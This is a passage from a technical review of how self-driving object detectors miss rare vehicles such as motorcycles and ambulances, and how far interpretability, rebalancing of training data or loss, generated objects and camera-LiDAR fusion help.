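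In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change only one thing in a scene, such as a traffic light's state or the presence of a stop sign, and found entries that responded consistently to the change. But the image, including its interactions with the planned route and the car's recent motion, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the entries. A detector doesn't receive a route or a speed, so its entries should be easier to connect with things in the image.

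The same approach could show whether a detector has an entry for "motorcycle" or "ambulance", and whether that entry is active when the detector misses such a vehicle. Testing would still be necessary. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that heatmaps for single entries can be misleading, for example when an entry represents lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image.

### Removing the dog, or the rider

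The most direct way to test whether a detector relies on something is to remove it. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 used dog-related concepts to detect frisbees. When they painted the dog out of an image, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts inside the network lowered the raw frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog, and had no significant effect in images without one.

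Surfboard detection depended on people in the same way. In the training images, 97% of the surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of the people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the person concepts lowered the surfboard scores more than switching off the surfboard concepts lowered the person scores. In some images, switching off three background concepts was enough to make the detector miss the surfboard. When a class has few examples, it is more likely that nearly all of them include the same other object by chance.

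Detectors depend on context much more for some classes than for others. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) blacked out either the background or the object. Without the background, Faster R-CNN's result for bottles fell by 61%, but its result for sinks improved by 2%. When the object was blacked out, Faster R-CNN and YOLO could still identify traffic lights from the surroundings.

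The result for sinks seems to conflict with Petsiuk and colleagues' heatmaps, which showed a detector using the tap to find the sink. Both findings could be right even for the same detector, which might use the tap when it is visible and find the sink without it when it isn't. A heatmap shows what contributed to one detection, but testing whether the detector needed it requires removing it.

To test whether a detector relies on riders to find motorcycles, researchers could take 100 motorcycles that it finds with their riders, paint out the riders, and count how many it still finds. As a control, they would instead paint out an equally large patch of background near each motorcycle. If the detector still found 95 motorcycles after the control edit but only 60 without riders, it would clearly depend on riders. None of the studies above ran this test.

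Image-editing tools can spoil such experiments by changing parts of the image outside the requested region. Kuturin and colleagues compared images before and after editing and found that, with one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region, compared with about 1% or less for two others. If an edit removes the rider and the motorcycle score drops, the cause might be a subtle change to the motorcycle itself.

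### Generating rare combinations

Real recordings rarely contain the same vehicle in two colours or at two angles with everything else unchanged. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, generate such images with a series of models:

1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side.
2. An image generator redraws the car in a chosen colour, following its outlines.
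3. Another model turns it to a chosen angle, and an upscaler sharpens the result.
4. The program sets the car's size and position.
5. The background is either a plain colour or a street scene generated from a text description.

This takes about 50 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. Boreiko and colleagues made 16 random versions of each combination, to separate errors that persist from ones that depend on a detail of a single image. The table shows three errors that occurred in all 16 versions:

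| Generated car | Detector's answer | Change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple SUV on a foggy beach | FCOS: bus | Larger in the image | Car in 13 of 16 |
| Purple coupé on a foggy street | FCOS: suitcase | Turned by 10 degrees | Car in 16 of 16 |
| Orange Smart car on a rainy lawn | RetinaNet: truck or bus | Painted black | Car |

Faster R-CNN made no errors on the original images of these three cars, so the generated cars were recognisable. It had its own blind spots, such as always mistaking a small sports car on a grey background for an aeroplane when the car was at a certain angle. RetinaNet classified one yellow sports car on a grey background as a motorcycle every time, and the large YOLOv5x6 did so half the time. Across all the plain-background images, error rates ranged from 7% for YOLOv5x6 to 59% for the small YOLOv5n.

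A heatmap of the purple coupé might have highlighted its bodywork or its windows, but it couldn't have shown that rotating the car by ten degrees changed the detector's label between "car" and "suitcase". The error is so specific that a normal test set would probably never include an image that triggers it.

The successor study, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), used 1,200 controlled street scenes, some with two cars. YOLOv5x6 does very well on standard benchmarks, but it did worse than Faster R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR on the two-car scenes that exposed systematic errors.

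Both studies tested detectors on cars. Boreiko and colleagues expect their method to work for other objects that are common in the image generators' training data. This is a serious limitation for rare vehicles, because a generator that has seen few auto-rickshaws may draw them badly, and a detector that misses a badly drawn auto-rickshaw hasn't necessarily failed. They also didn't retrain any detector on the generated images, so it's unclear whether doing so would fix the errors or just move them to other angles and colours.

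### Can a miss be traced to particular training images?

The most direct method would be to remove one training image, retrain the detector and see whether it still misses the motorcycle. Doing this for every image takes far too much computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which estimates how the trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

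A simpler version compares gradients. Let g_miss be the gradient of the loss on the missed motorcycle and g_train the gradient on one training image. A small training step of size η on that image changes the loss on the motorcycle by approximately

−η (g_miss · g_train)

If the product is positive, the training image helps the network detect the motorcycle. If it is negative, the image makes the miss worse.

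*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the cosine between such gradients to find harmful training images, then makes heatmaps of the regions responsible. In one example, a classifier labelled a sheep as a dog, and the two most influential training images were a dalmatian and a picture of a dog with a sheep. Finding the second image is useful because a person can correct an image that has two animals but only one label.

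Published results of this kind are for classifiers, and there seem to be none yet for a detector's misses. The method may also be poorly suited to class imbalance. In the earlier example of a training step, each car pushed the motorcycle score down by only 0.05. An attribution method would therefore return a long list of correctly labelled cars, each slightly harmful, and removing any one would change almost nothing.

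It should work better for labelling mistakes. If annotators overlooked a motorcycle that the network scores at 0.3, training pushes that score down by 0.3, six times as hard as it does for one of those cars. A few dozen such images could make the detector much worse at finding a scarce class, and they would stand out in the list.

Even then the estimates may be wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the course of training and points out that users can't currently tell how large the errors are. Errors can arise when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, for example because it assumes a different rule for updating the weights.

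Another approach is to look for what a group of misses has in common. *HiBug2* (2025) sorts errors by attributes of the object, the background and the whole image. It separates problems with the data, such as rare cases and misleading correlations, from inherent difficulties such as small size and occlusion. An engineer can use the results to decide what kind of image to collect, but they don't identify any training image as the cause.

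### Have explanations led to repairs that work?

The person detector in *Enhancing the Fairness and Performance of Edge Cameras with Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) often missed people in wheelchairs and people partly hidden behind objects. D-RISE heatmaps suggested that it detected people by their whole bodies. The researchers inspected the training labels and found boxes that extended beyond the edges of the image, as if to include parts of the body the camera hadn't captured. They cut the boxes off at the image edges and trained the detector for ten more rounds.

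They compared the detector before and after on 1,000 images:

| Result | Images before | Images after |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people detected | 855 | 834 |
| Too many people detected | 17 | 13 |
| Right number, boxes correct | 108 | 133 |
| Right number, boxes wrong | 20 | 20 |

The number of images with too few detections fell by 21, or 2.5%. All 1,000 images came from the training set, and Nguyen and colleagues show only a few examples of improvement on new images. They also didn't train a second copy of the detector for ten more rounds on the old labels, so the extra training alone might explain the gain. A simple program that looks for coordinates outside the image would have found the faulty labels without heatmaps.

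The evidence is better for repairs that began with an intervention. Kuturin and colleagues' first network scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images. When they converted the generated test images to the file format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. The network had largely learned to tell file formats apart. This would have been hard to see in a heatmap, because compression affects the whole image.

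The first repair converted the generated training images to the same format. The repaired network scored 0.998 on similarly converted test images but detected only 25% of generated images in their original files. It had apparently learned to recognise the conversion instead. Applying the same final conversion to both classes raised the score on original files by 0.176, averaged over repeated training runs. That repair worked on new images, but the failed one would have looked just as good in tests on converted files alone.

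*Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) reports the closest result for objects in scenes. Removing context from some training images made models rely on it less, without reducing their performance. For a detector that depends on riders, the equivalent would be to add images of motorcycles without riders to the training set, or to paint out some of the riders already in it.

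### The case for heatmaps and the case against

The main argument for heatmaps is that they quickly provide ideas about what to test. ODAM explains a box in milliseconds, while SCROD needs most of a minute to generate one image. There are too many possible edits to try them all, and few engineers would think of removing a dog to see whether it affects the detection of a frisbee. In that case, an explanation provided the idea and an edited image confirmed it. Some methods also pass strict deletion tests, so the ideas should be better than random guesses.

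The main argument against heatmap explanations is that a wrong heatmap looks much like a right one. If a heatmap highlights a motorcycle's rider, an engineer might conclude that the detector needs the rider. The engineer could then spend months collecting images of motorcycles without riders, even though the network's architecture produced the pattern. The risk is greatest for misses, where the scores are low and rescaling can make a faint map look bright.

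A wrong heatmap does little harm if the engineer tests it. If the heatmap for a motorcycle highlights the rider, for example, the engineer can paint out the rider in a hundred images in an afternoon and check whether the motorcycle scores change. If they hardly change, the engineer knows not to trust the heatmap. A wrong heatmap does more harm in a crash investigation or a safety report, where people may accept it as evidence without testing it.

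It is still unknown whether heatmaps save time overall. To test this, one could give two teams the same detector, budget and list of missed motorcycles, let only one team use heatmaps, and compare the recall of the repaired detectors on new recordings.

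## How far does rebalancing the training data or the loss help?

If a detector misses motorcycles because it trained on too few of them, engineers usually start with the data they have, because recording more is slow and expensive. They can show the detector rare classes more often, make errors on those classes count more in the loss, or correct the scores after training. They can also make new examples by pasting labelled objects into other scenes or generating objects from scratch.

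### Repeating images

The usual rule for resampling, as Yaman and colleagues give it, repeats each training image r times:

r = max(1, √(t/f))

Here f is the share of training images that contain the class, and t is a threshold the engineer chooses. A class gets a factor above 1 only if f is below t. An image with several classes takes the highest of their factors. Because of the square root, a class 100 times rarer than the threshold gets a factor of 10 rather than 100.

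Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, counted the classes in the nuScenes training frames. (A frame is one moment of a recording, with all its camera images and its LiDAR scan.) Motorcycles appear in 6,435 of 28,130 frames, so f is 0.23. The 49 ambulance boxes can be in at most 49 of the dataset's roughly 40,000 frames, so f is about 0.0012 or less. If it is 0.0012, the factors are:

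| Threshold t | Ambulance | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 1.1 |

A threshold of 0.001 works best on LVIS, but here it would repeat neither cars nor motorcycles. Frames with motorcycles are repeated only when the threshold exceeds 0.23. Cars outnumber motorcycles forty to one, but almost one frame in four contains a motorcycle, so a rule based on frame counts doesn't treat motorcycles as rare.

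Yaman and colleagues' instance-aware variant replaces f with √(f_image × f_box), where f_box is the class's share of all boxes. Motorcycles make up 1.1% of the boxes in Zhu and colleagues' count, which lowers the combined value to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, motorcycles then get a factor of 1.4.

Both rules help a lot on LVIS, but almost only where examples are very scarce. The table gives the box AP of a Mask R-CNN for classes grouped by how many training images contain them:

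| Training | Up to 10 images | 11 to 100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.0 | 12.3 | 29.6 |
| Repeat factor | 9.2 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Instance-aware repeat factor | 14.1 | 22.8 | 30.7 |

Each version trained for 12 passes through the data, and repeating images makes a pass longer, so some of the gain may come from extra training. The results also depend on the threshold t. With t at 0.1, the instance-aware rule scored only 6.0 on the rarest classes and did worse than no resampling on the most common ones (28.0). Under the simpler formula with the same threshold, if a class had only one image among 100,000, that image would appear a hundred times per pass, and the network can memorise an image repeated that often.

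Some reported gains from resampling can't be due to resampling. Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training*, tested both rules on drone images of fire, smoke, people and lakes, with t set to 0.0001. Every class appears in at least 31% of the images, so both rules give every image a repeat factor of 1 and change nothing. Yet the reported mAP rose by 8% with each. It rose by 17% with a new exponential rule, although that rule shows images with lakes only about 2% more often than the others. Chance or some other difference between the runs more likely explains these gains.

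### Balancing the classes in 3D detection

Zhu and colleagues, who won the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge, rebalanced the frames more aggressively. For each of the ten classes, they drew 12,810 frames at random from those containing it. The new training set had 128,100 frames, 4.6 times as many as before, with many duplicates.

The training data was still far from balanced after frames were repeated. Cars outnumbered motorcycles by 32 to 1, down from 41 to 1. Because 98% of the original frames contain a car, repeating a frame for its motorcycle usually repeats cars too. *Image-Level or Object-Level?* (2021) identifies this as a general limitation of repeating images, and proposes storing rare objects in a memory bank so that training can also repeat them individually.

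Even so, mAP rose from 37.7 to 42.6. But if both versions made the same number of passes over their data, the resampled one trained on 4.6 times as many frames, which could explain part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues also grouped similar classes, such as motorcycles and bicycles, and gave each group its own output layer so that cars could not dominate them. That added another 2.2 points.

A newer detector gained much less from the same sampling. In *DatasetEquity*, a 2023 study from Ford, Shrivastava, Zhang and colleagues trained a camera-only version of BEVFusion with and without class-balanced sampling. The sampling raised mAP from 32.0 to 32.5. It raised the nuScenes detection score more, from 33.8 to 39.5, mainly because it improved the estimates of heading, speed and attributes.

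### Focal loss

Reweighting leaves the images alone and changes how much each error counts. The best-known example is focal loss, which Lin and colleagues designed for RetinaNet. It multiplies the standard loss by a factor that shrinks as the detector gets closer to the right answer:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log(p)

Here p is the score for the correct answer, and γ is usually 2. A background candidate that scores 0.01 for "object" has p = 0.99, so the factor is 0.0001. In the earlier example, 100,000 such candidates added about 1,000 to the standard loss, but they add only 0.1 to the focal loss. The loss from ten candidates on real objects that score 0.1 falls from 23 to 19, so the objects now make up nearly all of the loss.

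The focal loss formula contains no class counts, so a motorcycle that scores 0.1 gets the same factor as a car that scores 0.1, even though the data still has forty times as many cars. Scarce classes benefit indirectly, because easily recognised cars push the motorcycle score down less. If a network couldn't tell motorcycles from cars at all, the motorcycle score would settle at about 0.20 with focal loss, compared with 0.024 with the standard loss. That is an improvement, but still well below a threshold of 0.5.

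All the detectors in Shrivastava and colleagues' study already used focal loss. One of them, DD3D, had an average precision of 16.3 for cars but only 1.5 for cyclists on the driving dataset KITTI, so focal loss had not solved the problem.

### Equalization loss and seesaw loss

Equalization loss, from Tan and colleagues, does use class counts. For a candidate on an object, it multiplies the loss term of each class j by

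w_j = 1 − T(f_j)(1 − y_j)

where y_j is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. T(f_j) is 1 if the class's share of images is below a cutoff, and 0 if it is above. For a scarce class, w_j is therefore 0 whenever the object belongs to another class. On background candidates, every weight stays at 1.

In the earlier training step, equalization loss would remove the downward push of 2.0 from the forty cars and keep the 1.0 from the patches of road, but only if motorcycles were below the frequency cutoff. Motorcycles appear in 23% of frames, so they would be above a cutoff of 1%.

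Removing the suppression is also not enough for the scarcest classes. In *On Model Calibration for Long-Tailed Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) list an AP of only 2.1 on the rare LVIS classes for a detector trained with equalization loss, compared with 12.3 for a similar detector with repeat-factor sampling.

Seesaw loss has no cutoff. It reduces the push gradually according to how unequal two classes are, using what Duan and colleagues describe as two reweighting factors. For an object of class i, it replaces the usual softmax score with

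p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + Σ S_ij e^(z_j))

where the sum runs over the other classes j, and S_ij = M_ij × C_ij:

- M_ij = (N_j/N_i)^0.8 if class j has fewer examples than class i, and 1 otherwise
- C_ij = (p_j/p_i)² if the object currently scores higher for j than for i, and 1 otherwise

N is the number of training examples, and the C factor uses the ordinary softmax scores. The exponents are the usual settings.

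For a car and the motorcycle class, M is (1/40)^0.8, or 0.05, so the push from the forty cars falls from 2.0 to about 0.1. The C factor keeps the network from classifying everything as a motorcycle. If a car scores 0.6 for "motorcycle" and only 0.2 for "car", C is 9 and S rises to 0.47, which restores much of the push for that mistake.

On LVIS, Alexandridis and colleagues found that seesaw loss raised average precision (AP) from 17.9 to 24.0 on rare classes and from 31.8 to 32.2 on frequent ones. The baseline already used repeat-factor sampling, so reweighting the loss can improve on resampling alone. Yaman and colleagues found the same with another reweighted loss, which reached a rare-class AP of 13.3 alone and 19.4 with instance-aware sampling.

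### Weighting unusual images

Shrivastava and colleagues' own method gives more weight to images that look unusual, whatever their labels. A pretrained network summarises each image as a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar images. If p is the size of an image's cluster divided by the size of the largest one, the image's loss gets the weight

W = (η + (1 − p)^γ) / (η + 1)

The KITTI test used η = 1 and γ = 5, which give an image from the largest cluster a weight of 0.5 and one from a very small cluster a weight close to 1. An unusual image therefore counts at most twice as much as a typical one.

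The study advertises a gain of over 200% for cyclists, who have 1,627 labelled examples in KITTI compared with 28,742 for cars. These are DD3D's AP scores for three-dimensional boxes on the test set:

| Class and difficulty | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, easy | 2.4 | 7.2 | +203% |
| Cyclist, moderate | 1.5 | 4.6 | +203% |
| Cyclist, hard | 1.3 | 4.1 | +213% |
| Car, easy | 23.2 | 21.7 | −6% |
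| Car, moderate | 16.3 | 14.8 | −9% |
| Car, hard | 14.2 | 12.9 | −9% |

At moderate difficulty, the cyclist score tripled from 1.5 to 4.6, which is still very poor, and the car score fell by 1.6 points. The method changed little on the much larger nuScenes dataset, where BEVFormer's mAP on the test set rose from 42.4 to 43.0. For the camera-only BEVFusion trained without class-balanced sampling, the new weights lowered mAP by 0.8 points but raised the nuScenes detection score.

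### Correcting the scores after training

The cheapest remedy needs no training at all. Pan and colleagues divide each class's exponentiated raw score by a power of its number of training images, N, leave the background score alone, and recompute the final scores:

score for class c = (e^(z_c)/N_c^γ) / (Σ e^(z_k)/N_k^γ + e^(z_background))

The sum runs over all object classes. The exponent γ sets the strength of the correction, and 5,000 training images are enough to choose it. Alexandridis and colleagues make much the same correction by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share.

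In the earlier example with prior odds, a clear motorcycle scored only 0.33 because its prior odds were 40 times lower than a car's. Suppose the correction leaves the car scores as they are and multiplies the motorcycle odds by 40. The clear motorcycle is now well above a threshold of 0.5, but so is some clutter:

| Candidate | Evidence for a motorcycle | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
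| Clear motorcycle | 200 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Bin beside a parked scooter | 15 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Shadow on the road | 5 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

With the correction, the detector reports a motorcycle when the evidence favors one by 10 to 1, rather than 400 to 1. But if there is still only one motorcycle for every 400 pieces of clutter, candidates with evidence of exactly 10 to 1 will include 40 pieces of clutter for every motorcycle. An engineer could get the same result in this example by keeping the original scores and lowering the threshold for motorcycles alone from 0.5 to 0.024. In practice, the best threshold is probably between those two values, depending on how many false alarms are acceptable.

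Alexandridis and colleagues measured this trade-off on LVIS by estimating how much AP the detector lost to each kind of error. Correcting for class frequency reduced the AP lost to misnaming from 31.8 to 20.5 points but raised the AP lost to false alarms on background from 1.8 to 3.3. The AP lost to objects with no detection at all hardly changed (6.8 before, 6.5 after). Misnaming is the largest source of error on LVIS because the dataset has more than 1,200 classes. With ten driving classes there are fewer possible wrong names, so the extra false alarms would probably matter more.

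Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the correction helps mostly by keeping boxes that the detector had already found but scored too low. On a detector trained with repeat-factor sampling, it raised AP on rare classes from 12.3 to 19.3 and average recall on those classes from 13.7 to 28.8. LVIS scoring normally keeps only the 300 highest-scoring boxes per image, which often excludes boxes for rare classes. When they limited the number of boxes per class instead, rare-class AP rose only from 20.1 to 20.6, so the correction had hardly improved the ranking of boxes within each class. A car's detector also discards boxes that score below a threshold, so the correction could greatly increase recall there too, along with false alarms.

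When Pan and colleagues also scaled down the background score, AP fell, most of all for the rare classes, because patches of background began to outrank real objects.

### Pasting and generating objects

Copy-paste puts a rare object in a new setting, whereas repeating a frame shows the network the same motorcycle in the same place. Zhu and colleagues cut labelled objects out of LiDAR scans and placed them on the ground in other scans, adding two motorcycles, six bicycles and six construction vehicles to each frame, along with objects of the other classes. This raised mAP from 35.7 to 37.7. However, the pasted objects are still copies of the same vehicles, they can end up in implausible places, and pasting LiDAR points alone does not help a detector that also needs the object to appear in the camera image.

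Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, generate new objects for both sensors:

1. A vision-language model, a model trained on images with text, describes a subtype of the class, such as a bulldozer, and gives its real dimensions.
2. The program picks a position for the object, and an image generator draws it into that part of a real street image.
3. A vision-language model checks the result. It must confirm that the subtype is right and that the size and placement are plausible, and it must see no visible flaws.
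4. A depth model turns the drawn object into 3D points. The program scales them to the right height and thins them out to match the pattern of a real LiDAR.
5. The program rejects the object if it has fewer than five points or if any dimension is more than 50% off the description.

The program then inserts the remaining objects into the training scenes and deletes LiDAR points that they would hide. Between 71% and 77% of about 550,000 candidates for nuScenes passed both checks, depending on the models used. Each candidate takes about four seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

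Lee and colleagues tried four combinations of checking and depth models. The table shows the range of AP on nuScenes:

| Class | CenterPoint with copy-paste | CenterPoint with VERIA | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with VERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction vehicle | 21.9 | 23.2 to 24.8 | 28.4 | 30.1 to 31.3 |
| Motorcycle | 68.7 | 69.3 to 69.7 | 69.9 | 71.8 to 73.2 |
| Bicycle | 57.1 | 58.1 to 59.9 | 54.0 | 58.8 to 60.3 |

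VERIA's gains are larger for BEVFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR, than for CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR. But BEVFusion's baseline apparently had no pasted objects, so some of its improvement may come from adding objects of any kind. For CenterPoint, two earlier methods of generating objects did about as well as VERIA. The checks are clearly useful, since without them CenterPoint did worse with generated objects than with copies of real ones.

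On Lyft, another driving dataset, BEVFusion's AP rose from 1.6 to between 1.9 and 3.1 for motorcycles, and from 4.9 to between 5.5 and 6.2 for bicycles. The best motorcycle result is almost double the baseline, but the detector still performs very poorly on this class.

VERIA is designed to generate different types of construction vehicle, so this class is a good test of whether more variety in the training data improves detection. The gain of two or three points suggests that variety helps, but the class still scores far below motorcycles. Either the generated machines are not realistic enough or something else makes the class hard to detect, such as having to locate the centre of a long vehicle.

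### Dozens of examples or thousands

On LVIS, every remedy helps the scarcest classes most. The table shows the points of AP gained by classes with different numbers of training images:

| Remedy | Up to 10 images | 11 to 100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat factor | +9.2 | +9.0 | +0.4 |
| Instance-aware repeat factor | +14.1 | +10.5 | +1.1 |
| Seesaw loss, added to resampling | +6.1 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
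| Score correction, added to resampling | +7.0 | +2.9 | +0.4 |

The rows come from different detectors, so they can't reliably show which remedy is best. But classes with dozens of images gained between 1 and 11 points, while those with more than 100 gained about one point or less. Alexandridis and colleagues' full correction, which also accounts for position, added only about half a point on COCO, where most classes have thousands of examples.

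Measured by AP, rebalancing should do little for motorcycles, which have about 10,000 training boxes in nuScenes. But AP barely changes when all of a class's confidence scores rise. If every class shares one confidence threshold, such a rise can turn many misses into detections, as may have happened in Phan and Yamamoto's reweighting experiment. A team that cares about motorcycles should therefore try a separate threshold for them before retraining.

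Rebalancing would probably help less with ambulances than it did with the rarest LVIS classes. Those classes have up to ten different photographs each, whereas nuScenes may contain only two ambulances, and repeating those two adds no variety. Generated ambulances could add variety, but nobody could have measured the benefit on Lyft, because its validation recordings contain only one emergency vehicle. Lee and colleagues left emergency vehicles out for that reason.

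## How far do other sensors and pretrained models help?

The web has many photographs of ambulances, and a model pretrained on them may recognise vehicles that rarely appear in the driving data.

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, another turns each caption into a list of the same length, and training makes the lists of matching pairs similar. A detector built on such a model names an object by comparing the object's list with the lists for "car", "ambulance" and so on. These text lists replace the class weights in the last layer. An ordinary detector learns those weights from labelled boxes, which works badly for scarce classes.

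*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector on five labelled examples of each of the 18 classes in nuImages. With pretraining on LVIS, the detector reached an AP of 2.0. With more pretraining images, and CLIP's text lists in place of learned class weights, AP rose to 15.1. Using thirty examples per class instead of five raised it only to 17.2. The added pretraining images and CLIP's text lists therefore helped far more than the extra examples, although the rarest classes still scored only 4.8.

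### Position from the LiDAR, name from the camera

Ma and colleagues bring in outside knowledge through the camera. Boxes on flat images are much cheaper to draw than three-dimensional ones, and the images don't need matching LiDAR scans, so an image detector can learn from far more data. They train CenterPoint on LiDAR scans and, separately, a transformer called DINO on images. DINO has already learned from the large image collections ImageNet and COCO. A program then merges the two lists of detections:

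1. It projects each LiDAR box onto the camera image and pairs it with a camera box if their IoU is high enough.
2. If the paired boxes have different class names, it keeps the LiDAR's position and takes the name and score from the camera.
3. If the names agree, it combines the two scores.
4. If a LiDAR box has no partner, it multiplies the score by 0.4.
5. If a camera box has no partner, it deletes the box.

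The two detectors' scores are not directly comparable, because LiDAR detectors tend to be underconfident. The program therefore divides each class's raw score by a constant, tuned on validation data, before converting it to a value between 0 and 1. It combines the results for class c as follows:

p(c | camera, LiDAR) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | LiDAR) / p(c)

Each detector's score already includes the prior p(c), so multiplying the scores counts the prior twice, and dividing by the prior removes the extra copy. Suppose the camera gives a motorcycle 0.6, the LiDAR gives it 0.3, and the prior is 0.1. In odds, the combined result is (3/2 × 3/7) ÷ 1/9 = 5.8, or a score of 0.85. Even the LiDAR's low score of 0.3 counts as evidence for a motorcycle, because it is three times the prior. The formula assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. This is reasonable in the dark, which affects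 only the camera, but less so for a motorcycle half hidden behind a van.

The table shows mAP on nuScenes as Ma and colleagues added each step:

| Step added | Rarest classes | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| Training on broad and narrow class names | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| Fusion with DINO | 14.4 | 47.9 |
| More labelled images for DINO, from nuImages | 18.6 | 49.8 |
| Calibrated scores | 18.7 | 50.5 |
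| Scores combined by the formula | 20.0 | 51.4 |

Fusion with DINO contributed 10.1 of the 16.5 points gained on the rarest classes, and the extra images added 4.2. AP for emergency vehicles reached 21.4, about twice CenterPoint's, and AP for personal mobility devices such as scooters rose from 0.1 to 19.3.

Adding a camera is not enough by itself. CMT also uses both sensors but scores only 4.8 on the rarest classes. The quality of the image detector matters a great deal. In a separate comparison, CenterPoint scored 7.7 on the rarest classes when fused with FCOS3D, which estimates three-dimensional boxes from images, and 16.7 when fused with DINO. Ma and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that used only the part of the image inside each LiDAR box. It made the results worse, probably because the crops left out the surroundings.

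Two-wheeler detection improves less if the detector already uses cameras well. On the ten-class benchmark, adding DINO to CMT raised AP from 66.7 to 69.9 for bicycles but only from 76.2 to 76.4 for motorcycles.

Fusion can also depend on knowing exactly how the sensors are mounted. At 30 metres, an error of one degree shifts a projected point by half a metre, nearly the width of a bicycle. When Ma and colleagues added random errors of about one degree to the assumed angles, one detector's mAP fell from 51.4 to 48.7, while CMT's hardly changed.

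### Broad and narrow class names

The second row of the table comes from giving each training object three labels. A child, for example, counts as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". Each label has its own output and its own loss, so a high "pedestrian" score doesn't push the "child" score down. The broad labels are meant to help the network detect an ambulance using features it learned for "vehicle", mostly from cars. The program ignores these labels when the detector is in use.

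The gains are small and uneven. AP rose from 4.3 to 8.7 for pushchairs, from 48.5 to 50.2 for bicycles and from 62.8 to 63.2 for motorcycles, but stayed at 0.1 for children. A broad label can't help a detector tell a child from an adult, since both are pedestrians. With PointPillars, mAP on the rarest classes fell from 3.4 to 2.9, and Yang and colleagues found that the method didn't help their detector either.

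A simpler change to CenterPoint helped much more. The original design sorts classes into groups, each with its own output layers. Ma and colleagues replaced these with one larger set shared by all 18 classes. AP rose from 48.9 to 62.8 for motorcycles and from 0.1 to 10.3 for emergency vehicles. They also stopped boxes of one class from deleting overlapping boxes of another, because boxes of common classes tend to have higher scores and would usually delete those of rare classes. Some of the failure on rare classes therefore came from a design made for ten classes, which engineers can fix without new data. On the ten-class benchmark, the same change raised mAP by less than a point.

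### Objects the LiDAR missed

If the LiDAR detector misses a motorcycle, late fusion can't recover it, because it deletes any DINO box that has no matching LiDAR box, even one DINO scored 0.95. Ma and colleagues chose this rule because they expected unmatched camera boxes to be mostly false alarms, since LiDAR detectors usually find most objects. But their examples include partly hidden cars that DINO found and the combined system missed.

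Fusion lowers average recall from 66.0% with CenterPoint alone to 49.1% for objects less than 40% visible, and from 80.1% to 78.7% for objects at least 80% visible. This is possibly because DINO mislabels some half-hidden objects and the wrong label replaces the right one. AP still rises because the system produces fewer false alarms and more correct labels. The combined system labels rare vehicles much better but finds slightly fewer objects.

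### FOMO-3D: boxes from both sensors

Yang and colleagues designed FOMO-3D so that the camera can add objects the LiDAR missed. It uses two large pretrained models without retraining them. OWLv2 learned from more than 10 billion images with text and finds objects that match a phrase, such as "an ambulance". Metric3Dv2 estimates how far away each pixel is. FOMO-3D works in four steps:

1. CenterPoint proposes boxes from the LiDAR scan.
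2. OWLv2 finds boxes in the camera images, and Metric3Dv2's distance at the centre of each box gives a first estimate of its position.
3. The network corrects this estimate using LiDAR and image features along the line of sight, up to 5 metres nearer or farther on nuScenes.
4. It merges the two sets of boxes. Attention layers then refine each box using OWLv2's image features, the LiDAR features and the other objects in the scene.

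On nuScenes, FOMO-3D scores 80.2 for motorcycles and 72.8 for bicycles, compared with 75.9 and 70.0 for late fusion. On the rarest classes, it scores 27.6 compared with 20.0.

Most of the improvement on the rarest classes came from recognising objects better, not from finding more of them. A LiDAR-only version scored 10.6 on these classes. Adding OWLv2's features in the last step raised the score to 24.7, and adding boxes proposed from camera images raised it to 27.6. But the benchmark probably understates the value of the camera's boxes, because nuScenes has no labels for objects without LiDAR or radar points.

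Yang and colleagues also tested FOMO-3D on highway recordings, at distances up to 230 metres. Its AP was higher than that of a LiDAR-only version for cyclists (79.3 versus 74.8) and pedestrians (68.7 versus 58.4), but only slightly higher for vehicles (87.2 versus 86.7). Late fusion reached 76.2 for cyclists. The cyclist result is less certain than the others because cyclists are rare on highways and some distance ranges had none. The dataset has no separate class for motorcycles.

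### SemLT3D: cameras only

Many cars have no LiDAR. SemLT3D, by Vo and colleagues, needs only cameras and uses CLIP mainly to train its detector. During training, a program cuts each labelled object out of the image, and CLIP scores how similar the cutout is to each of the 18 class names. The detector learns to reproduce these scores. An ordinary label for a police car is 1 for "emergency vehicle" and 0 for every other class. CLIP's scores can also show that the police car looks somewhat like a car and not at all like a bicycle.

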